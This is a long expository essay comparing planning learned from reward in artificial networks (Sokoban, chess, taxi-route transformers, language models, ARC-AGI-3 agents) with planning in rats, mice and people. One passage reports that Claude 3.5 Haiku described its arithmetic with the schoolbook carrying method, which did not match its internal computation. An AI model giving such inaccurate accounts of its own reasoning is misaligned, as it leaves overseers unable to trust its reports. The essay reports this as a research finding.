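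The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an even simpler network that solves loop-free mazes without comparing routes. It marks dead ends and works back from them. At each intersection, it rules out the way ahead if every branch has failed and keeps it if one leads to a goal. The post calls the network a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points in such a maze, but adds that it can pursue only a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network's task is harder because the boards can contain loops, different boxes could go to the same target, and the order of pushes matters.

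"Planning" is still a fair description of what the Sokoban network does. It forms sequences of future moves, drops those that run into obstacles, and acts on what remains. It mostly evaluates whether a path works, and much less how good the path is. A rat that meets a barrier in the three-path maze mainly needs to work out which paths are open, but an animal choosing between a small meal nearby and a larger one further away also needs to judge how good each option is.

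### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess tests whether a network can learn to look ahead when an opponent also moves. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the program's built-in tree search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

In positions where the best line of play was clear, a probe trained on the network's activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In a second test, replacing the activity on the square where a piece would land two turns later with activity from a slightly altered position made the network much less likely to find the right first move. The same replacement had little effect on most other squares. The network therefore used information about a later move to choose the present one.

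This result extends the evidence to a different game and a different type of network, a transformer, which can pass information directly between distant squares. But Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Looking two turns ahead along one strong line is much less than forming several lines and choosing between them. Leela's network also did not learn from reward alone. Unlike the Sokoban network, it was trained to predict the moves that a built-in tree search had favoured, so it may have learned to look ahead by imitating a planner.

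### Small boards and a helpful design

The Sokoban network's planner depended on its architecture as well as on reward. The designers gave the network a memory with one location for each square and connections between neighbouring squares, and let it run several passes before each move. Moving a box by one square changes only neighbouring locations, and does so in the same way everywhere on the board, so a single kernel can learn what a push to the right does and apply it everywhere. In Guez and colleagues' tests, a network with a similar memory but without the board-like layout solved only 74% of levels after the same number of training steps.

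A board-like memory does not guarantee that a network will learn to plan, and it may not be necessary. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. But both games take place on small grids, and both networks process their input as a grid. The researchers consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without such structure.

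Even on Sokoban boards, the learned process has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues built zigzag levels, which the network could solve only up to 15 by 15 because activity faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the weights of some connections by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, but increasing the weights further could make the activity chaotic or leave the network unable to drop a bad path. A conventional search program would not have this problem, because its stored steps do not fade as it adds more.

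The network's representation of what each action does is also fixed after training. A new wall causes little difficulty because walls are part of the network's input, so the same kernels can build a path around it. But if pushing a box to the right suddenly moved it upwards, the kernels would extend every path in the wrong direction, and only further training could correct them.

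## How do artificial agents do on tests of flexibility?

The Sokoban network sees the whole board at every step, so it never has to remember where a wall is, whereas a foraging animal sees only its immediate surroundings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from research on animal behaviour to study artificial agents with the same limited view as the animal.

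### Foraging in an unfamiliar place

Their agents live in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares with a new layout in every episode. An agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, get enough sleep and avoid predators. The reward at each step is:

reward = 0.1 × (1 + s_health + s_food + s_drink + s_energy)

Each s is +1 when that resource is above half its maximum and −1 when it is below. An agent in good condition therefore receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and one that is hungry but otherwise well receives 0.3. The agent gets no extra reward for remembering a lake or finding a direct route to it.

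The agents learned by a model-free actor-critic method and had a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. After training, they explored each new landscape in widening loops, then returned to known food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less, seen more cows and met fewer predators. The researchers froze the network's connections during these tests, so the agents must have stored each new layout in the network's activity. Agents without memory did much worse.

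The evidence that these agents planned is weaker. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could use the network's activity to estimate, better than chance, where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. But an agent that regularly returns to the same lake has a predictable future even if it never plans a route. Unlike Bush and colleagues, who altered the Sokoban network's activity, the researchers did not change the activity to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. They also did not block a familiar route.

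The agents also did not learn from reward alone. In the experiments where researchers could read the agents' future positions from the network's activity, training corrected the network's estimate of the agent's position relative to its starting point. Without this correction, the researchers could no longer read positions from the activity, and the agents did worse in large landscapes, though not in small ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this training to the learning that animals do without reward. Their results are good evidence that model-free training can produce flexible foraging, but not that reward alone produced the agents' knowledge of space.

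### Taxi routes with forced detours

An earlier test did force agents off their routes, but these agents had not learned from reward. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The networks learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing a map of the 4,580 intersections.

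One network learned from shortest routes, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from random walks, which wander before they reach their destination. The researchers then sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to the destination. The table shows how often the completed route was valid.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
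|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step, about 68% of such routes would contain no forced turn. The first network completed 69% of its routes, so a single forced turn was probably enough to make most routes fail. Its training data contained only taxis on the best path to their destination, whereas the second network's data included many taxis that were off course.

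Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the second network had no coherent map. When they drew the streets implied by its routes, some pointed in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. From the activity and a legal move, they could also identify the next intersection 89% of the time, so the network had learned most of a transition model.

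The network also used this map. In 200 test cases, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the activity for the taxi's location with the activity for another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new location in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

The network's mistakes came mainly from losing track of its location. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true location weakens and the signal for another intersection can replace it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. Repeated detours create these conditions, which are very rare in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, success on a severe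 detour test rose from 63% to 72%. An animal that fails a detour could likewise have a good map but be wrong about where it is.

The network trained on shortest routes lacked a good map. The researchers could reliably read only 13% of intersections from it, and it failed on all the severe detours. It did have what they call a goal compass, a signal for the direction of the destination. The random-walk network also has one, and chooses mainly by favouring legal turns that lead towards the destination. This requires a map and a goal compass but no sequence of future turns, so passing this detour test is not evidence of planning.

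The test also differs from Tolman and Honzik's in that a forced turn puts the taxi somewhere unexpected but leaves every street open. The network therefore never has to infer that one closed street blocks two of its routes.

### Detours and moved rewards in words

Experimenters can test language models directly on a closed route by describing one in writing. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned experiments on human planning into short written problems. In one, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $50. The experimenters then describe a change to the model and ask which room it would enter from the lobby to get the most money.

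| Change | Best first room | GPT-4's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Room 5 now holds $100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A new room, 7, leads directly to room 6 | 7 | 0.56 |
| The usual door to room 6 is blocked, but rooms 7 and 8 lead there | 7 | 0.55 |

The scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over several layouts, some much larger than this one. They are hard to interpret on their own because a guess between two doors would be right half the time.

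Some of the larger layouts consisted of tight clusters of places with few links between them. GPT-4 could list which places were directly connected. But when it had to find the shortest path to a place in the next cluster, it failed all 30 attempts at the setting with the least randomness, and succeeded at most 10% of the time at other settings. It invented connections, took needlessly long routes or went round in circles. Momennejad and colleagues suspect that it did better on small layouts because the problem already spelled out every route, and the model only had to change one step.

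Agents with built-in planning can fail such tests too. Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which MuZero and a version of Dreamer did not adapt when only the rewards changed. Simulating the future does not help an agent adapt if its learned model still predicts the old reward.

These results are from language models of 2023, which mostly answered without first reasoning step by step. Asking GPT-4 to reason this way raised its score on the shortcut through a new room from 0.56 to 1.00, but did not help when the shortcut was a portal that could lead to any room.

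### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model that answers without written reasoning may still plan internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their company, Anthropic, often chooses a rhyme before writing the line of verse that ends with it. Language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time, so the model could instead have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

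Researchers built a more readable approximation of a language model, made of units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. In one test, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

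The researchers then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it changed to fit. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The changes had this effect only when made at the line break.

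As in the Sokoban experiments, changing one part of a plan reorganised the rest. The model represents more than one possible end point and chooses earlier words that lead to one of them. However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the features.

More than one model seems to plan rhymes. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing internal activity with a simpler method altered both the rhymes and the words before them in 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

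Neither study shows that reward taught the models to plan ahead. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in human writing, and a model that anticipates a rhyme will better predict the words leading up to it. Learned planning can therefore arise without reward if another training signal favours looking ahead.

### Reasoning as text

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as a working memory. A model can write down two routes, rule out the first because it is closed, and continue with the second. The written reasoning can run to thousands of words, whereas the computation behind a single word is limited to a fixed number of layers.

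In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* how much reward could improve such reasoning. The company started with a model trained to predict text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. One version, R1-Zero, was given no worked examples during this stage. It wrote several solutions to each problem and was rewarded for a correct final answer and for separating its reasoning from the answer, but not for individual steps.

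The method compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the words in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The group average replaces a critic's prediction, so the numerator of the advantage (the reward minus the average) works much like a reward prediction error for a whole solution.

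R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its solutions became much longer, and it more often checked its work or switched approaches, though no one had written these habits into the training procedure.

But if all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, and this model had already been trained on text with many examples of people working through problems and correcting themselves. Repeated training could still turn a rare habit into a reliable method, or combine several habits in a new way. This case falls between the two possibilities for reward learning, because reward did more than supply values to a finished planner but had far more to build on than in the Sokoban network.

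A model's written reasoning may not match the network's internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Internally, it computed the approximate size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths, then combined them into 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce the answer. Reasoning that comes before an answer can influence it, but to measure how much, experimenters need to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

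### Newer agents and closed routes

Recent models can sometimes turn back from a blocked route. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a system in which a language model directs a second network that moves through simulated buildings. In one case, the second network got stuck in an aisle, and the language model, GPT-6 Astra, tried to move ahead directly. When that also failed, it went back to an earlier point, took the other aisle and reached the goal. This is very close to what Tolman and Honzik's rats did. However, the researchers selected this case as one of four successes, so it does not show how often the system recovers.

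Other tests have found less flexibility. A later version of *IndustryNav* (2025), which tests agents in simulated industrial sites, includes cases from GPT-6 Astra and several other recent models, also chosen as illustrations. Some agents avoided obstacles and recovered from mistakes, but others kept going in circles. Even when a model's reasoning described an obstacle or a loop, the model did not always act on it.

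*PlanBench-XL* (2026) makes a more systematic comparison by having agents solve problems with a series of software tools and blocking some of the possible sequences. Accuracy was much lower when only the longest sequence still worked than when only the shortest did. In the three-path maze, this would be like often failing when path 3 was the only way left. But a longer sequence also gives an agent more chances to make an ordinary mistake, so the drop may not come from a failure to look for another route.

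Training in written reasoning may help with navigation. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), models moved through grids they could only partly see. Many tended to move right whatever the situation and sometimes got trapped in a corner, but most of the models trained to reason did this less. Only GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B almost never ran into walls on the way to a goal. These models also differ from the others in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

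### Games without instructions

In all these tests, the agent is given a goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead uses interactive games with no stated rules or goal. Players have to discover both by acting and watching what happens, and people can solve all of the games.

AI models scored close to zero on these games when the foundation released them in March 2026. The April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best score as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the newer model of that name had scored 30.16%. Both scores come from a set of unpublished games, which models are less likely to have learned in training.

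GPT-6 Astra got two scores on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differed because of the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is not tailored to any company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model retains from earlier in a game. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score is a real result for a larger system that includes OpenAI's memory features.

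These scores make it hard to argue that current AI systems can only repeat solutions to familiar problems, but they do not show how a system solves a new one. It might try out sequences of moves in its written reasoning, or work them out inside the network before writing anything. It might also recognise a similarity to games from its training, or act mostly at random until something works and then repeat that. A system could do several of these within one game.

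A game in which one action suddenly changes its effect would help distinguish systems that plan from those that repeat what worked. A system that plans with an up-to-date model should change every plan that relied on the action after seeing the new effect once, while one that repeats what worked should fail separately in each situation. Researchers could also edit a plan in the system's written reasoning and see whether its moves follow the edited version. If the moves stay the same, the real plan may be inside the network, or there may be no plan. Finding out which would require reading and changing the network's activity, and for a commercial model like GPT-6 Astra, researchers need the company's cooperation to do this.

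## Does the brain learn to plan as such networks do?

The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward, but this does not show that animals learn to plan this way. The best-known theory of how they might do so concerns the prefrontal cortex.

### How dopamine could train a second learner

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) treat the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus that connect to it as one recurrent network. Its inputs are the animal's perceptions, last action and last reward, and its outputs are actions and estimates of value. Dopamine carries reward prediction errors that slowly adjust the network's connections by a model-free method. The animal faces a series of related tasks, so connections that suit only one are of little use.

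Under these conditions, training favours connections that let the network learn each new task through its activity alone:

new activity = f(W, old activity, input)

Here W stands for the strengths of all the connections, and f for the computation they carry out. Dopamine changes W by tiny amounts over many trials. The activity changes at every step and can carry information from one trial to the next even if W stays fixed.

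A cell could track how often pressing a lever brings food by keeping 80% of its activity after each press and adding 0.2 if the press was rewarded. If its activity starts at 0, three rewarded presses raise it to 0.2, 0.36 and then 0.49, and an unrewarded press lowers it to 0.39. This is the same as learning a value from prediction errors with a learning rate of 0.2, but the connection strengths that set the 80% and the 0.2 never change. Wang and colleagues call this effect meta-reinforcement learning because one process of learning from reward creates another.

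In one demonstration, researchers trained a simulated network on games in which it chose repeatedly between two options. Each new game gave the options new chances of paying out. After training, the researchers froze the network's connections and tested it on further games. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem. In another version, the two chances always added up to 1, and the network learned a method suited to those games that let it settle sooner. If every payout chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, one failure on the left lowers the best estimate for the left option to 1/3. The same failure raises the estimate for the right option to 2/3 when the chances add up to 1, but leaves it at 1/2 when they are unrelated.

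The theory also covers a classic finding by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after six trials. With enough practice, the monkeys chose correctly after a single trial with a new pair. Only 14 of 50 networks trained on a version of this task reached the same level, which suggests that reward does not reliably produce this ability, even in networks of the same design.

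Wang and colleagues also trained their network on the two-step task, in which each first choice usually leads to one of two screens and sometimes to the other. With its connections frozen, the network tended to switch its first choice after a rare transition led to a reward, as a model-based learner would. Its prediction errors closely followed those of a model-based algorithm and were unrelated to those of a model-free one, although its training was entirely model-free. In the model, the expected value used to compute each error comes from the prefrontal network, which would explain why an animal's dopamine reflects what it has inferred about a task.

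The simulation shows that reward can teach a network to use the structure of a task, but not that the network plans by forming sequences of actions and evaluating them. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, point out that it is unclear which algorithm emerges in such a network. The network might learn a fixed first choice for each recent pattern of reward, a shortcut that Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, suspect in highly trained animals.

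### Slow and fast learning in rodents

If Wang and colleagues are right, an animal's prefrontal connections must change for it to become good at a kind of task, but it can then adapt from trial to trial without further changes to them. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in mice that chose between two water spouts. One spout was more likely to give water, and the chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over many daily sessions, the mice learned to base their choices on recent rewards.

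In five mice, Hattori and colleagues used light after every choice to block a major form of synaptic strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex. Over 30 sessions, these mice learned more slowly than five controls. The same treatment had no detectable effect on five mice that had already mastered the task. But expert mice largely stopped using their recent rewards to guide their choices on trials in which the region's activity was silenced.

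This is good causal evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in both a slow process that changes connections and a fast one that relies on activity. Hattori and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine, so their results are not evidence that dopamine trains those connections. They also blocked only one form of synaptic change, so others could still contribute to the fast process.

Dopamine may matter little for the fast process. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice on a two-step task in which poking a left or right port gave access to an upper or lower one. Rewards strongly affected the mice's dopamine and their next choice. Yet activating dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome did not change the next choice in seven mice, nor did inhibiting them in another seven. Activating them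 just after the first choice did make the mice more likely to repeat it, so the stimulation was able to influence choices.

The result fits a trained network that learns about each reward through the senses, for example by tasting it. It counts against a variant that Wang and colleagues also simulated, in which the prefrontal network gets this information from dopamine. In that variant, extra dopamine at the outcome should have shifted the next choice.

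Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose a different training signal for the cortex. In their model, a recurrent cortical network learns only to predict what the animal will observe next, and a second network, representing the basal ganglia, learns values and actions from reward. After training, the cortical activity tracked which port was better, and the system's choices showed the model-based pattern. It did not plan, because it made each prediction only after selecting an action. If the brain works this way, the cortex learns the structure of a task from errors in predicting events, as Blodgett's rats may have done in their unrewarded runs, and the animal uses reward only to learn how to act on that knowledge. The experiment cannot be used to distinguish between the two accounts of training, because the mice were already experts at the task.

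Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded prefrontal activity while four rats learned to forage in three patches with two reward ports each. The chance of reward in a patch fell while a rat stayed there and recovered after it left. At first the rats usually stayed until the rewards ran out. Later they made short visits elsewhere and then returned to the best patch, even when the other patch had just rewarded them. Over the same period, prefrontal activity related to the value of leaving began to reset strongly as a rat travelled to a new patch, before it found out whether there was a reward.

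Sun and colleagues conclude that learning reshaped existing patterns of activity. Those patterns may have been learned rather than inborn, because the rats had already spent one to two weeks on a simpler version of the task.

### Learning when to think

None of these tasks required an animal to consider a long sequence of moves. In 2024 Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar extended the idea of a trained prefrontal network to a maze task that did require this. The maze was a four-by-four grid with walls, and a player who left by one edge reappeared at the opposite one. Players had 20 seconds in each maze to find a reward on a hidden square. Each time they found it, the game moved them to a random square, and they tried to return to the reward as many times as possible.

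The agent was a recurrent network of 100 units that could either move or simulate a path of up to eight moves. It drew each simulated move from its own policy, used a learned world model to predict where the move would lead, and stopped if the simulated path reached the goal. The network then received the path as input, along with whether it had succeeded. This input changed the network's activity, and therefore its next choice, but not its connections.

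A simulated path took 120 milliseconds of game time and a real move took 400, so thinking was worthwhile only if each simulated path shortened the route by more than 0.3 moves on average. Over 8 million practice mazes, the agent learned when to think. It ended up simulating a path at about 30% of its opportunities, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just arrived at a new starting square. The Sokoban network seems to have learned something similar, since its pacing also gave up a little reward for more time to compute.

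The content of the simulated paths affected how well the agent performed. When the researchers made the agent simulate more paths before setting off, it reached the goal in fewer moves, and the benefit continued up to at least 15 paths. The benefit was much smaller if the network went through the same steps without receiving the results. A successful path made the agent more likely to take the first move it had imagined, and a failed path made it less likely. The agent also earned less reward when it could not simulate at all, or when it simulated just as often but at random times.

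This agent meets the definition of planning used for Sokoban, but its designers supplied the ability to simulate. They made it imagine moves in order from its current square, set how far it could look ahead, and fed the result back into the network. They also trained it to predict its next square and the location of the goal, so its world model did not come from reward alone. It learned from reward when to simulate and how to use the result. Its planning therefore falls between AlphaZero's, which is built in, and the Sokoban network's, which is learned.

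To compare the agent with people, the researchers had 94 people play the same game online. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by taking the response time and subtracting the time needed to see the maze and press a key, which they had measured in mazes that displayed the best path. People also thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of each trip. When they led the agent along the same routes, it was more likely to simulate a path at points where the person had thought for longer.

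However, the correlation was only 0.19, and distance from the goal alone predicted people's thinking times better (0.27). When the researchers controlled for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.07. Most planning methods would need more time for a longer route, so the comparison gives little support to the agent's method in particular. People had also understood the game from written instructions, without millions of practice mazes.

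Jensen and colleagues reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats among moving barriers. The first step of a replay matched the rat's next move more often when the replay reached the home well without crossing a barrier than when it did not. They found no reliable difference on trips to a well whose location the rat did not know. These results could mean that a successful replay changes what the rat does, or that a rat already inclined to take a good route tends both to replay it and to run it.

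The researchers therefore looked at rats that produced several replays without moving. Later replays in a series reached the home well more often, relative to chance, than the first one did, as expected if each replay improves the policy that generates the next. However, the researchers could not rule out that the rats were more likely to stop after a successful replay, which could change the proportions without any improvement. They also could not tell from the recordings whether rats learn when thinking is worth the time. The rats had to wait between rewards, so thinking had little downside, and they did not stay longer at a well when home was further away.

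Results from the eight-arm maze remain a problem for this account, because replaying an arm did not make a rat more or less likely to enter it. Jensen and colleagues predict that replay directly changes prefrontal activity, in favour of the replayed actions if the path turns out better than expected and against them if it turns out worse. Simultaneous recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex could test this.

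### What evolution may have supplied

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with the idea that reward builds the brain's planner. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge of the world, but evolution has set how it learns and uses what it has learned. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits for hunger, pain and other drives, and sends the learning part its rewards. On this view, an animal learns what its world is like and what is worth pursuing, but not how to search for a plan. Its brain would be more like MuZero, which learns a model but has a built-in search procedure, than like the Sokoban network.

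This is a serious objection, but planning may depend on both evolution and lifetime learning. Wang and colleagues' theory also relies on innate structure, since evolution has to provide the recurrent loops and the dopamine signal. An animal with an inborn way of learning can still acquire new methods, as Harlow's monkeys did. Evolution might provide replay, and the animal might learn from reward how to use it, much as Jensen and colleagues' agent does.

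Mice escaping a threat, for example, have to learn where the routes go, but not that a short one is better. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice in a new arena learned its layout while exploring, before anything had threatened them. When a threat came, they tended to choose the shortest route to the shelter.

*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a result that is hard to reconcile with any theory that puts learned planning in the cortex. Mutant mice lacking both neocortex and hippocampus still learned complex routes through a labyrinth within hours, did well on similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. They were slower mainly because they explored less efficiently.

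Zheng and colleagues argue that the rest of the brain has little opportunity to reorganise for the task in a few hours. But the mutants had lacked a cortex and hippocampus since long before the experiment, so other regions may already have taken over some of their functions. Healthy mice may still use the cortex to learn routes. The result shows that rapid route learning does not require a prefrontal network trained by dopamine, but the ability may not be inborn, since dopamine also reaches regions outside the cortex and could have trained them earlier in life.

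### Ten rewards against 250 million steps

The most obvious difference between animals and these networks is how much experience they need. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice wander for a night between their home cage and a dark labyrinth with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. One dead end gave thirsty mice a drop of water. To reach it directly, a mouse had to choose correctly among three options at six junctions in a row, which a mouse choosing at random would manage on average once in 729 attempts.

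All ten thirsty mice found the water within about half an hour. After roughly ten drops, their rate of wrong turns on the way to it had fallen by almost two thirds, and late in the night about three quarters of these trips were perfect. Some time after first finding the water, at least five of the ten suddenly began to take long, direct paths to it from elsewhere in the maze. Mice also found a direct way out on their first deep trip into the maze, usually by a different route from the one in.

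Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban network for 250 million steps. A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 decisions an hour, so it would need 14 years without rest to make as many. At the 15,000 decisions a night that Rosenberg and colleagues found typical, a mouse that spent every night of a two-year life there would make only about 11 million. The comparison is rough, because a step in Sokoban is often trivial compared with a choice at a junction. Still, the gap makes it unlikely that a mouse acquires a planner from scratch in the way the network did.

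But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the mouse's ten rewards taught it one maze, while the network's 250 million steps taught it a method for solving new boards without further training. In meta-reinforcement learning terms, the mouse's night corresponds to a single game after training. The network's training would correspond to everything that prepared the mouse for mazes, including its earlier life and its ancestors' evolution. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can grasp a new video game in minutes, whereas programs needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play.

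Rosenberg and colleagues' mice did seem to enter the maze already prepared to explore it. They rarely turned back at a junction and preferred to alternate left and right turns. These simple rules accounted for most of the efficiency of their exploration, and were almost identical in all 19 mice analysed, whether or not the maze held water for them. Because mice naturally live in tunnels, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the rules may be innate. By contrast, they cite a laboratory task in which a mouse needs about 10,000 trials over several weeks to learn which of two ways to turn a steering wheel in response to a light. Mice apparently learn fast when a task suits their existing tendencies, and may otherwise need nearly as much training as an artificial network.

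Experience within a lifetime can also prepare animals for new mazes. Pereira and colleagues trained eight mice on a series of elevated mazes and marked a new goal with a light on every trial. They examined the mice's choices at junctions where the shortest path did not start in the direction of the goal. On the first day in their first complex maze, the mice chose the shortest path only slightly more often than chance. On the first day in each of the next two, they chose it well above chance, even though the researchers had designed the second complex maze to be especially misleading. The mice may have learned how to learn a maze, as Harlow's monkeys learned how to learn about objects. They may also have needed time to stop heading straight for the light, which had worked in the open maze they had practised on.

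### Connections that keep changing

Wang and colleagues, Jensen and colleagues and the Sokoban researchers all froze their networks' connections after training, so they could attribute any further adaptation to the networks' activity. An animal's connections are never frozen, so when a rat takes a new route, it is harder to tell whether the rat worked it out or some of its synapses have just changed.

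Expert mice in Hattori and colleagues' experiment adapted normally without one kind of synaptic change in one region, which suggests that the difference matters less over a single session. It matters more over days and weeks. The Sokoban network cannot update what it has learned about pushes without further training, but an animal can revise its model while it keeps acting, as Sun and colleagues' rats did when rewards began to follow a new rule. Engineers could also let a network keep learning, so the difference comes from how the networks in these particular experiments were used, not from a limit on artificial agents.

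### How each connection gets its correction

The networks also learn by backpropagation, which the brain probably cannot use in the same form. This method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* contrasts this with synapses, which biologists know strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together. It is unclear how information about the whole brain's performance could reach each synapse with such precision.

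Suppose that an input of 1 reaches an output cell through two intermediate cells, A and B. A excites the output cell with a strength of 2, B inhibits it with a strength of −1, and the output is too low by 1. Backpropagation multiplies this error by the strength of each intermediate cell's connection to the output cell. It therefore strengthens the input's connection to A by an amount proportional to 2 and weakens its connection to B by an amount proportional to 1. Adjusting the earlier connections in this way requires information about the strengths of the later ones.

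Dopamine reaches many synapses at once. If it strengthened every connection between active cells after a better-than-expected result, it would strengthen the connections to both A and B. The change at B would undo part of the benefit of the change at A. Learning could still succeed over many trials, but more slowly. The problem becomes harder when many cells lie between an input and an action.

Hattori and colleagues acknowledge that their mice and their simulated networks may have changed their connections by different rules. Different rules could still produce similar results, and the researchers did find that value signals developed in similar ways in both. But they compared the two on simple choices, not on planning. Reward and backpropagation together trained a recurrent network to plan in Sokoban. This shows that such a network can contain a planner, but it does not show that dopamine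 could train one.

The two-part model of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues would make dopamine's task easier. A prediction of the next observation can be wrong in many specific ways, so its errors contain more information than a single number for reward. But their simulation trained the cortical network with an artificial method, so it does not show how real synapses would use this information.

### One path at a time or many at once

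Brains and networks do not seem to search in the same way, even if both can learn to plan. A hippocampal replay usually follows one path, forwards or backwards, and another replay may then follow a different one. Jensen and colleagues' agent is designed to do the same, whereas the Sokoban network extends several paths at once.

When an agent simulates one path at a time, its thinking time grows with the number of paths. Fifteen simulated paths take Jensen and colleagues' agent 1.8 seconds, long enough for four or five real moves, so it benefits from learning when to stop simulating. Each result can also influence which path the agent simulates next, so it does not have to follow every option. A network that extends paths in parallel can explore more of them in the same time, but it needs somewhere to store them all, such as the Sokoban network's board-like memory.

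The contrast may be smaller than it appears. Researchers usually count only events that decode as one continuous path, so they could mistake a burst that represented two paths at once for noise and exclude it. The prefrontal cortex might also compare several paths at once while the hippocampus replays one. Recordings of replay alone therefore cannot establish that an animal considers only one route at a time.

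## What does a planner trained by reward come to want?

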